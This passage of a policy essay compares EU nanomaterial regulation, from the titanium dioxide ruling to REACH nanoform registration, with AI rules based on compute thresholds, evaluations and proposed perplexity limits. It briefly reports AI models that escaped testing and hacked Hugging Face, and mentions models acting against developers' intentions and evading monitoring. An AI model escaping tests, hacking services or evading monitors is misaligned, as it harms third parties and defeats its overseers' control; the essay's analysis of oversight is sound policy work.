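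The Court did not rule on whether cancer caused by lung overload counts as an intrinsic property of a substance, because it had already decided the case on the flaw in the assessment. The question will matter for other dusts that dissolve poorly, and for any new attempt to classify titanium dioxide.

### Unproven safety and proven hazard

The courts found that the EU had not properly established the hazard it had declared, but they did not find that titanium dioxide powder is safe. The judgment left the ban on E171 in place, because that ban rests on a different law and on evidence about swallowing the pigment. A company can therefore sell titanium dioxide powder without the EU's cancer warning but cannot put the pigment in food.

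| | Food additives | Most nanomaterials in cosmetics | Hazard classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position before a decision | Manufacturers may not use the substance | Companies may sell after notifying | No official EU classification |
| What changes it | A finding that the use is safe | A potential risk, which may rest partly on missing data | Reliable evidence of a hazard |
| Effect of weak evidence | Supports a ban | Supports a ban if there is also a reason for concern | Undermines the classification |

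A gap in the evidence can therefore help a regulator under one law and defeat it under another. If officials restrict a product because its safety is unproven, a company cannot overturn the restriction merely by pointing out that the studies are poor, and usually has to supply better ones. If officials declare a hazard, the company can overturn that finding by showing a flaw in the main study, without producing new safety data.

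Regulators have good reason to require more evidence for declaring a hazard than for restricting a use because data are missing. If they state that a substance is suspected of causing cancer, customers and other regulators will rely on that statement, and it may affect uses that involve little exposure. A restriction based on missing data requires only a finding that nobody yet knows enough to allow a particular use. Officials who have only enough evidence for that finding face less legal risk if they restrict the use without declaring a hazard.

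### Bans on safe products

The main objection to precautionary defaults is that they remove safe products from sale. Some of the twelve banned cosmetic ingredients may well be harmless in the small amounts people would have used. Nobody knows how many, because the companies did not supply the data. As the face cream example suggests, products with small sales are the most likely to disappear, whatever their risk. Large companies can also afford tests that small ones cannot, and the Commission estimates that 98 per cent of the EU's cosmetics businesses are small or medium-sized.

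The European Commission regulation that banned the twelve ingredients also allowed nanoscale hydroxyapatite, a form of the mineral in tooth enamel, in toothpaste and mouthwash. The SCCS had enough data to conclude in March 2023 that it was safe at up to 10 per cent in toothpaste and 0.465 per cent in mouthwash.

The permission covers only uncoated, rod-shaped particles, and at least 95.8 per cent of them must be less than three times as long as they are wide. Manufacturers may not use the ingredient in products that people could inhale, such as sprays, because the committee had received no data on inhalation. The Commission thus permitted the forms and uses that the evidence covered without permitting everything sold under the same chemical name.

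The best reply to the objection is that a company can keep a product on the market by producing good data, as happened with hydroxyapatite. That case was easier than most, though, because the material already occurs in teeth and the market for toothpaste is large. The maker of an expensive cream containing colloidal gold might never recover the cost of similar studies. Losing a cosmetic is tolerable because consumers can usually buy another, but a mistaken ban on a useful medical material would be much more serious.

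The reply also depends on companies being able to run tests that regulators will accept. When the EU adopted the Cosmetics Regulation in 2009, many standard toxicity tests did not work reliably on nanomaterials. A strict ban until proof of safety would have kept safe materials off the market along with dangerous ones, however much their makers spent on testing. By 2023 the SCCS could assess one material in enough detail to set limits on the shape of its particles.

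## Size definitions, test methods and European registration, 2006 to 2026

The EU's cosmetics and food laws each deal with one kind of product. REACH, its main chemicals law, covers most substances that firms make or import, on the principle of "no data, no market". When REACH took effect in 2007, a year after the EU adopted it, it contained no specific provisions for nanomaterials, according to ANSES, and requirements for data on them did not apply until 2020. In the meantime, EU officials had to decide what counted as a nanomaterial, and scientists had to work out how to test one.

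### Counting particles

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) defines a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Laboratories must size the individual particles inside any clumps. The definition applies regardless of the maker's intentions, unlike the one in the Cosmetics Regulation. In its *Webinar on practical advice for registering nanoforms* (2020), the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) told firms that they might have to register even particles they had produced by accident.

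Suppose a powder contains 1,000 spheres 50 nanometres wide and 900 spheres 500 nanometres wide, all of the same density. A sphere's surface grows with the square of its diameter and its mass with the cube, so the nanoscale share depends heavily on what a laboratory measures:

| Measure | 50 nm spheres | 500 nm spheres | Nanoscale share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 900 | 53% |
| Surface area (number × diameter²) | 2.5 million | 225 million | 1.1% |
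| Mass (number × diameter³) | 125 million | 112.5 billion | 0.1% |

The powder is a nanomaterial, although its nanoscale particles make up only about a thousandth of its weight. If the manufacturer mixed in another 101 large spheres, just under half of the particles would be nanoscale and the powder would no longer qualify, even though it still contained all the small particles.

A 50 per cent threshold by mass would exclude many powders in which most particles are nanoscale, which is a good reason to count particles instead of weighing them.

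The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) kept the size range and the 50 per cent threshold but changed some wording, including a requirement that a nanomaterial "consist of" particles instead of containing them, as described in a European Commission staff paper (2022). ANSES called the new definition too restrictive and warned that it could weaken protection of public health and the environment. The effect on France's register looks modest, since a later ANSES check suggests that at most about a tenth of reports would drop out.

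REACH still used the 2011 definition in June 2025, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025). The OECD reports that the Commission was considering the newer definition for cosmetics and for REACH, the latter as part of a wider revision it planned to propose in December 2025. The European Parliament had refused a similar change to the definition for food. The same powder can therefore be a nanomaterial under one EU law but not another.

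### Size as a proxy for hazard

The definition is based on size, not evidence of harm, much as some AI rules are based on training compute. Size is a reasonable starting point because smaller particles have more surface per gram and a manufacturer can measure size without a toxicity study. But particles do not change suddenly at 100 nanometres. A solid sphere 99 nanometres across has only about 2 per cent more surface per gram than one 101 nanometres across.

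The definition also covers many familiar materials. Eurocolour and VdMi (2025), trade associations for makers of pigments and fillers, point out that many of their members' products have been on the market for decades or centuries. Synthesising a pigment often unavoidably produces nanoscale particles, and the resulting products meet the definition whether or not they are hazardous.

Size is also hard to measure. A technician can count particles under an electron microscope, but usually has to dry a liquid sample first, and drying can change the particles. Laser diffraction, which estimates size from the way particles scatter light, is quicker but may not distinguish a clump from a single particle of the same width. Companies raised the laser diffraction problem in ECHA's *Webinar on revised REACH annexes for nanomaterials* (2019), and the drying problem a few months later.

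Converting a measurement by mass into a count is also risky. In the example powder, an instrument that missed the finest 0.2 per cent of the material by mass would miss every nanoscale particle. The laboratory would then report no nanoscale particles, when in fact they make up 53 per cent of the particles by number.

An early JRC report on the 2011 definition gave practical examples of measurement problems that were then unsolved. More than a decade later, *Guidance on the implementation of the Commission Recommendation 2022/C 229/01* (Rauscher, Kestens and colleagues, 2023) gave firms and national authorities a decision tree for identifying nanomaterials. In June 2025 the JRC announced two more certified reference materials, titanium dioxide and barium sulfate. A laboratory can compare its measurement of one of these samples with the certified value, which helps it tell a faulty instrument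 from an unusual powder.

### Test methods before and after the deadline

Once a laboratory has identified a nanomaterial, a regulator still needs to know whether it is harmful. To test for harm, firms need validated methods, which give consistent and relevant results in different laboratories. Regulators rely heavily on the OECD's test guidelines because member governments accept results obtained under them, even from laboratories in other countries.

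The OECD's working party on manufactured nanomaterials ran a shared testing programme on 14 chosen materials. EPA compared these materials with its voluntary reports in 2009. Concentrating on a few representative materials let governments and firms divide the work and find out where the standard tests failed. The OECD has since adopted guidelines for measuring particle size and for testing whether particles stay dispersed in water, and has revised its inhalation tests to cover nanomaterials.

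Much of this work was unfinished when the new REACH requirements took effect in January 2020. At the webinar in February, a company told ECHA that it understood there were no agreed guidelines for testing nanoforms for any REACH requirement. ECHA replied that some suitable methods existed and referred firms to a list, but it left each firm to judge whether a listed method suited its nanoform. Another company complained that the commercial laboratories it would have to use were fully booked for a long time.

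Five years later, German authorities still lacked some internationally standardised tests that were sufficiently adapted to nanomaterials, according to the Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025).

Clumping also remains a problem. EFSA and Health Canada disagreed about E171 partly because some scientists had broken up the clumps before giving the pigment to animals. According to the OECD, RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, is leading a study from 2024 to 2026 on how much this matters. Scientists are giving rats food-grade titanium dioxide for 90 days to compare the effects of dispersed and clumped particles, and of giving them in food or through a tube. They will measure how much the gut absorbs and how much builds up in the body. The EU banned E171 about two years before the study began.

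Regulators can make some progress with imperfect methods. EFSA published guidance on nanomaterials in food in 2021. By mid-2025 it had fully applied that guidance to a food additive for the first time, when it assessed silicon dioxide.

### Orders that failed on appeal

ECHA tried to obtain data on nanomaterials before REACH specifically required such data. The agency can check a firm's registration and order the firm to supply missing information, and the firm can challenge the order before ECHA's Board of Appeal.

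In October 2016 the Board annulled ECHA orders that told four manufacturers of a silica-based substance to describe its "grades", "forms" and "nanoforms". According to Steptoe's *First BoA decisions issued on nanomaterial dossier evaluations under REACH*, neither REACH nor ECHA's guidance defined "grades" or "forms", and ECHA gave the words one meaning in its orders and another during the appeals. The manufacturers had registered the substance only as a nanomaterial, so they could not tell what else ECHA wanted to know about nanoforms. Steptoe represented the manufacturers, but in its own summary, quoted by JD Supra, ECHA also said the terms were too unclear for firms to know how to comply.

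The Board annulled another order, on titanium dioxide, according to ECHA's *Board of Appeal decision in an appeal concerning the registration requirements* (2017). ECHA had demanded details of the crystal phases, nanoforms and surface treatments that a registration covered. Nine appellants argued that the agency had no power to ask for these details.

A third dispute, about synthetic amorphous silica, went slightly better for ECHA. The Netherlands took on the evaluation of the substance in 2012, and in 2015 ECHA ordered manufacturers to supply information on the properties and uses of several types. In 2017 the Board annulled most of the requests because it found that ECHA had not shown enough reason for concern or made clear how the information would help resolve it. The Board upheld one request, for a study of the effects on animals of repeatedly inhaling one type of the silica, according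 to Bergeson & Campbell.

The manufacturers' complaint about unclear terms was fair, since a firm that does not know what a "form" is cannot tell whether it has described all of them. ECHA could have fixed this by drafting its orders better. The silica ruling was a more serious obstacle because it required ECHA to show reason to suspect a problem before demanding basic data on properties and uses. ECHA wanted that data partly to find out whether there was a problem. A general duty to supply the data would avoid this difficulty, because officials would not have to justify each request.

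### What REACH has required since 2020

Discussions on amending REACH began in 2013. In 2018 the committee of national governments that votes on changes to the law's technical annexes approved detailed data requirements for nanoforms. These applied from 1 January 2020, about seven years after the discussions began.

Every firm must now describe each nanoform it makes or imports, including its shape, crystal structure, surface treatment, surface area and number-based particle size distribution. It must also ensure that the registration contains hazard data for that nanoform. If the data come from tests on the ordinary substance or on another nanoform, the firm must explain why each test applies.

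Under REACH, a firm must register a substance once it makes or imports at least one tonne of it a year, counting all forms together. A company that makes 50 tonnes of ordinary zinc oxide and 200 kilograms of a zinc oxide nanoform each year must therefore register the nanoform and supply the data required at the 50-tonne level. A start-up that makes 900 kilograms of the same nanoform and nothing else does not have to register, although it makes more than four times as much of the nanoform. France's register has a threshold of 100 grams, so it covers both companies.

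Testing every nanoform separately would be very expensive, so firms may group similar ones into a set. ECHA's *How to prepare registration dossiers covering nanoforms* (2023) requires the firm to define clear boundaries for the set, such as a range of sizes and surface areas, and to justify assessing the hazard, exposure and risk of all its members together. If sixty combinations of size, shape and coating qualified as one set, a firm could submit one hazard dataset instead of sixty.

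Much therefore depends on how "similar" is interpreted. To decide whether two coatings belong in the same set, a firm has to know how the coating affects toxicity, and it may lack the data to show that. In August 2023, more than three years after the requirements took effect, ECHA started a two-year project to develop enforceable criteria for grouping nanoforms. Its researchers reviewed over 1,000 papers, drafted a decision tree and began testing it on case studies, according to the OECD.

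### Documenting a gap

Some of the required tests had no suitable method, so ECHA told firms to use existing data as far as possible and to explain why those data were relevant. If a firm needed new data and no suitable method was available, the procedure depended on the kind of test.

For the tests that REACH requires at lower tonnages, the firm could use a template on "practical constraints" to explain what prevented it from supplying the data, and attach this to the empty entry. Bergeson and Hutton (2020), in *ECHA Urges Companies to Provide More Data on Nanoforms*, report that the template was meant to help firms show that they had made all possible efforts. For the larger studies that REACH adds at 100 tonnes a year and above, the firm had to submit a testing proposal and note that the method was still under development.

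This was a sensible compromise. Strictly applying "no data, no market" would have removed products from sale because scientists had not finished designing a test, even if the manufacturer was willing to pay for it. Recording why data are missing also lets officials tell whether no method exists or the company was careless, which EPA and Defra had found hard to do with their voluntary forms.

A temporary excuse for missing data can become permanent. France had let firms leave gaps in their R-Nano reports if they gave a reason, and kept the option for years. ECHA's template was narrower, applying only where guidance or test methods were lacking. But German authorities complained in 2025 that firms often did not revise their registrations and that REACH did not oblige them to. A firm that explained a gap in 2020 could therefore still have the same explanation on file after a suitable method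 appeared.

### Ninety-five submissions

By 24 February 2020, less than eight weeks after the new requirements took effect, ECHA had received 95 submissions covering nanoforms of 36 substances. It had expected about 300 substances. According to Bergeson and Hutton, half of the submissions failed the completeness check, in which software and ECHA staff look for missing information. Passing this check does not mean that the data are good. About half of the submissions used sets of nanoforms, and many of those did not adequately explain the grouping.

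The estimate of 300 was uncertain. ECHA based it on the Belgian and French registers and a Commission catalogue of nanomaterials in cosmetics. It raised the estimate to 375 in June 2020 and later returned to about 300, according to the Nanotechnology Industries Association. Eurocolour checked the pigments, dyes and fillers on a public EU list of nanomaterials and judged 30 per cent of the entries to be wrong, partly because national registers included materials that did not meet the EU definition. If ECHA had wrongly counted the same share of its 300 substances, the true number was about 210. Firms would still have registered nanoforms of only 17 per cent of the substances, instead of 12 per cent.

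The figures of 95 and 36 cover only the first weeks of the new rules, and firms have registered more nanoforms since. But in 2025 there was still a gap between the numbers of registered and expected nanoforms. In their response to the German authorities' review that year, Eurocolour and VdMi disputed the explanation for the gap but not its existence.

ECHA warned in 2020 that unregistered nanomaterials within the scope of REACH were on the market illegally. National authorities enforce REACH, but they first have to find out that a product contains a nanoform its maker has not registered.

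### Two registrations that failed

A registration that looks complete can still be wrong, as two of ECHA's decisions from 2023 show. In one of them, *Decision on a compliance check of a set of nanoforms* (2023), ECHA found that manufacturers of silica nanoforms had reported particle sizes by mass, although the law requires them by number. In one example powder, the median particle size is 50 nanometres by number but 500 by mass.

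The manufacturers' silica figures were also inconsistent. They stated that in every nanoform in the set, at least 90 per cent of the particles were no larger than 100 nanometres, but elsewhere they gave the lowest such share in the set as 50 per cent.

The set was also broad. Surface area ranged from 4 to 1,000 square metres per gram, a 250-fold difference in one of the properties most likely to affect toxicity. The manufacturers maintained that this did not change the hazard and mentioned "two recent 90-day toxicity studies in rats", among other evidence. They may have been right, but they did not give ECHA the details it needed to assess the studies.

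The second decision, ECHA's *Decision on a compliance check* (2023), was about titanium dioxide. The registrant gave inconsistent information on crystal structure and tried to justify its set of nanoforms with tests of solubility and dustiness (how easily a powder gets into the air). None of the nanoforms tested for dustiness belonged to the set. Only one of those tested for solubility might have belonged, and the registrant had not described it well enough to tell.

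The registrant acknowledged that no animal studies had tested repeated oral doses of nanoscale titanium dioxide. It relied on feeding studies of another material, whose name ECHA redacted, and considered it unlikely that the nanoforms would differ much. That was a reasonable hypothesis, but the 2020 requirements were meant to make firms support such claims with evidence.

The silica case also shows how slow these checks are. ECHA began the check in July 2021, issued its decision in June 2023 and gave the manufacturers until April 2024 to comply. They had asked for twelve months instead of the three in ECHA's draft, but did not name any test they would run in that time. If they could not justify the set, every nanoform in it would count as unregistered, and national authorities could take action. The products remained on sale while ECHA and the manufacturers argued, as colloidal silver did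 during its long review.

### The German review and the industry's reply

Two decisions are too few to show how common such faults are. German federal authorities assessed the first five years of the new rules more broadly in *Information requirements for substances in nanoform* (2025), from BAuA, Germany's institute for occupational safety and health. They called the requirements a good first step, but the Federal Environment Ministry reports that many registrations still lacked data on the identity and properties of nanoforms.

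They gave several reasons besides the missing test methods. ECHA had examined only a few of the registrations in detail. Firms found the rules on sets too complicated to apply with confidence. The law also does not require a company that buys an ordinary substance and turns it into a nanoform to register the result. Germany sent the Commission proposals to amend REACH.

Eurocolour and VdMi rejected much of this. They maintained that registrations were complete and had "no data gaps", and that manufacturing a paint or plastic does not supply enough energy to break ordinary particles into nanoscale ones. They warned that a duty to look for new nanoforms further down the supply chain could mean checking millions of finished products, in which the original particles may be impossible to measure. They agreed that the rules on sets were too complicated, but wanted to simplify them because abolishing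 them would mean repeating animal studies for every commercial grade.

Their best argument was that old studies should still count. If a pigment has always contained nanoscale particles, then toxicologists who tested it in the 1980s were testing a nanomaterial, and rejecting their results only because the report did not use the word "nanoform" would waste money and animals. But it is difficult to prove what was in the sample. A manufacturer with unchanged specifications and good records may be able to do so. At the 2020 webinar, however, a company told ECHA that published studies of nanomaterials almost never describe the material well enough to match it to a particular set. ECHA replied that firms could not use a study to fill a gap in their data unless they could thoroughly identify the material tested.

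The claim that there were no data gaps is much harder to accept. ECHA's decisions on silica and titanium dioxide, both used as pigments or fillers, identified specific gaps. The German authorities reported similar problems in many more registrations, though ECHA's decisions do not prove that most were deficient.

Progress has been slow even for well-known substances. German authorities have been evaluating nanoforms of zinc oxide since 2017. They finished the environmental part in 2024 and found that the nanoforms they had data on were about as toxic to aquatic life as other zinc compounds (Bergeson and Hutton, 2024, *UBA Concludes REACH Evaluation of Environmental Aspects of Nano Zinc Oxide*). This suggested that existing hazard warnings for zinc would also suit these nanoforms. The full evaluation was still open in mid-2025. Germany had sent ECHA a second draft decision, which a committee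 of national representatives was due to discuss and adopt that December, according to the OECD.

### From size to shape

For carbon nanotubes, the EU has begun to replace size with properties more closely related to harm. The OECD reports that in October 2024 the EU, acting on a German proposal, published a classification of certain multi-walled carbon tubes as presumed human carcinogens and as toxic to organs after repeated exposure. The classification applies to tubes that are at least 5 micrometres long, between 30 nanometres and 3 micrometres in diameter, and more than three times as long as they are wide.

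This rule does not use the 100-nanometre limit. A tube 200 nanometres thick is too wide to be a nanomaterial but is classified if it is long enough, while a short nanotube is not. The 2008 mouse experiment had suggested that length was important, and a version of that finding entered EU classification law about sixteen years later.

German agencies are also considering whether to propose an EU restriction on other substances that form durable, carcinogenic fibres longer than 5 micrometres and thinner than 3. Under such a restriction, manufacturers would have to consider their fibres' shape and durability as well as their chemical name and whether they are nanoscale.

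## AI rules that depend on capability evaluations, 2023 to 2026

When the EU classified certain long nanotubes as carcinogens in 2024, officials could use a property that toxicologists had linked to harm. Lawmakers writing AI rules in the same period had no equivalent property. They decided which models to cover mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, and mostly let developers decide what to test for and which results would be too dangerous.

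### From promises to law

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new models before release, partly with outside experts. They did not specify what result should stop a release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

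Companies put such thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published rules linking a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer names in advance a capability it would find intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make a biological weapon, and then tests for it. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

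Governments soon began to demand information as well. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to give the federal government information, including safety test results, about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws.

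The case for starting with information is much the same as the one EPA made for its nanomaterials programme. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and officials get some power to check their claims. The important difference from EPA's programme is that SB 53 is mandatory for the developers it covers.

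### Training compute as a proxy

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over a very large body of text. For most such models a rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic involved:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. California's threshold is 10²⁶, ten times higher.

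| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above the EU threshold? | Above California's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Officials can also check the developer's figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran. Counting operations is easier than counting the particles in a clumped powder, although developers can still disagree over which operations to include.

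A computation threshold becomes less effective as developers find better methods, as Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023. If these methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, an eighth of California's threshold.

Recent Claude models show that this is a practical problem. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10²⁶ operations. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user replied there that Anthropic's wording is consistent with its largest models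 having used more.

Those smaller Claude models are not frontier models under California's definition, however capable they are. Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. But according to the National Law Review, the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new or substantially modified *frontier model*. So SB 53 would not have required a report for most of the year's Claude releases. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but a more secretive company could have released equally capable models without one.

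Most of these models probably exceed the EU threshold. A model trained with a fifth of the compute in California's threshold would still have used twice the EU's. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law.

California has less room to adjust. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the Legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and then every year, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. EU chemicals law was still using its 2011 size definition in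 2025, which is good reason to worry about a threshold that only a legislature can correct.

Lowering California's threshold to 10²⁵ operations would not solve the problem for long. The state would cover more of the current leading models, along with older and weaker ones that used a lot of computation. If methods kept improving, developers would eventually train dangerous models below the new threshold too.

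### What developers must report

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

| | What triggers the duty | What developers report, and to whom | Is a particular test required? | Who chooses the danger threshold? | What happens if an evaluation is inconclusive |
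|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | The model's existence and serious incidents, to the Commission and its AI Office; technical documents on request | No, but developers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods | The developer, though the Commission can intervene | All duties continue, but no rule decides whether the developer may release the model |
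| EU Code of Practice | Signing the Code, for models with systemic risk | A safety framework and a report on each model, to the AI Office | No single test | The developer | The developer must allow a safety margin, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Framework and transparency reports, to the public; serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use, to the state's emergency office | No | The developer | The law has no rule, but a large developer must follow its own framework |
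| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | A published framework; serious incidents within 72 hours, to the state | No | The developer | Broadly as in California |

Californian developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the California Legislature, these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as are companies' risk assessments of models they use only internally. The exemption protects security details and trade secrets, but it also prevents outside researchers from comparing what a company reports privately with what it publishes. The confidentiality rules of France's nanomaterials register caused a similar problem.

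None of the four sets of rules requires every developer to run a particular test, partly because a test written into law in 2025 could have been too easy for the models of 2026. But when each developer picks its own tests and thresholds, officials may receive reports that they cannot compare.

### When the result is unclear

Suppose a developer recruits 50 novices for a simulated biological task. Eight of the 25 with access to the model succeed, compared with five of the 25 without it. The model appears to raise the success rate by 12 percentage points, from 20 to 32 per cent. But with so few participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 36. If the developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once the model raises the success rate by 20 points, the developer cannot tell from this trial whether the model has crossed that threshold.

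In California, a developer with an unclear evaluation result could publish it and release the model. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk and summarise what they found, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that risk. It does not require them to treat an unclear result as dangerous.

The developer's own framework can change that. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that had promised to apply stronger safeguards whenever it could not rule out a dangerous capability would have to apply them after this trial. One that had promised only to "consider all available evidence" would have much more freedom and would avoid some of the legal risk. Developers can also change their frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons.

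In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stricter kind of rule, a precautionary default it had set for itself. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with biological and similar weapons.

The EU's Code deals with uncertainty more directly by requiring a developer that signs it to include a safety margin when setting its threshold. The margin must allow for weaknesses in the tests, including poor elicitation, in which testers fail to bring out everything a model can do. The developer chooses both the threshold and the margin, and may go ahead only if it determines that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the example, a developer with a margin of 10 points would act once the measured increase reached 10, so a result of 12 would trigger the safeguards. With a margin of 5 points, it would not act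 until the increase reached 15, so the same result would not trigger them.

The Commission can challenge that choice. It can demand information, evaluate the model itself, require the developer to reduce the risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or order it off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To do any of this well, its officials must be able to judge whether the developer's evaluation was good enough.

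The AI Act sets one clear default for missing evidence. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the arguments are not well enough supported, the Commission rejects them and the developer's duties remain. An inconclusive evaluation therefore leaves the developer under supervision but does not bar the model from the market.

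EPA's 2008 nanotube order at least specified in advance that the company could expand production after an equivocal result. An early version of New York's bill might have led to a stricter outcome, because it would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But a trial like the one above cannot show whether the risk is unreasonable, so lawmakers would still have needed to decide whether the state must prove danger or the developer must prove safety.

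### Stricter proposals and federal override

Some companies now want more regulation than they did before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had opposed the law, but asked the state to strengthen it after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

In November 2026 California's government recommended that the state, rather than each developer, set baseline standards. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The testing proposal would restore something close to the independent audit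 requirement that legislators removed from SB 53 before passing it. If the state set the standards, it could also decide what happens when a test is inconclusive.

International commitments are still much looser. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", so a company could keep the promise and still decide that such testing was not appropriate for its next model. The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

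Federal politicians may yet override the state laws. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. A bipartisan House draft bill would block state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft had stopped California from applying its law and planning a stronger one in November.

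The Senate draft would make inconclusive evaluations more important. Officials who can only collect reports can file an unclear result and ask for another, but officials who can block a release must decide whether doubt is enough to block it. A company may then challenge that decision in court, as titanium dioxide manufacturers did with the EU's cancer label.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI has proposed a threshold based on the result of training instead of its cost. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI developers to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. One possible measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity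 and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare models.

To calculate it, testers show the model a passage one token at a time and record the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. They average these results over the whole passage:

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Better prediction lowers both numbers. Testers measure them after pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems and behaving as they want.

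Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specified milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The agreement would be a precautionary default, since developers would have to stop at the limit until they finished the safety research.

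A loss limit has an advantage over a compute threshold because it would still apply to a model trained more efficiently. If a developer learns to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the computation, the new model falls below a compute threshold but has the same loss as the old one.

The measure needs standardising before companies can share it. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.8 and about 0.63. A limit of 0.7 would stop only the second company. Developers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to agree on a passage that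 none of them had used in training.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but listed three drawbacks, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The most serious is that pretraining loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet Anthropic's internal index of overall capability scores them at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

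Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the limit by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making the model weaker. A manufacturer could similarly avoid the EU's nanomaterial definition by mixing enough coarse grains into a powder. Limiting pretraining would also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

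These are strong objections to using loss alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. All of these are more directly related to the danger than compute is, but developers would have to evaluate the finished model to obtain them. As in the trial with novices, an inconclusive measurement would not show whether the model had crossed the limit.

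### Regulating developers instead of models

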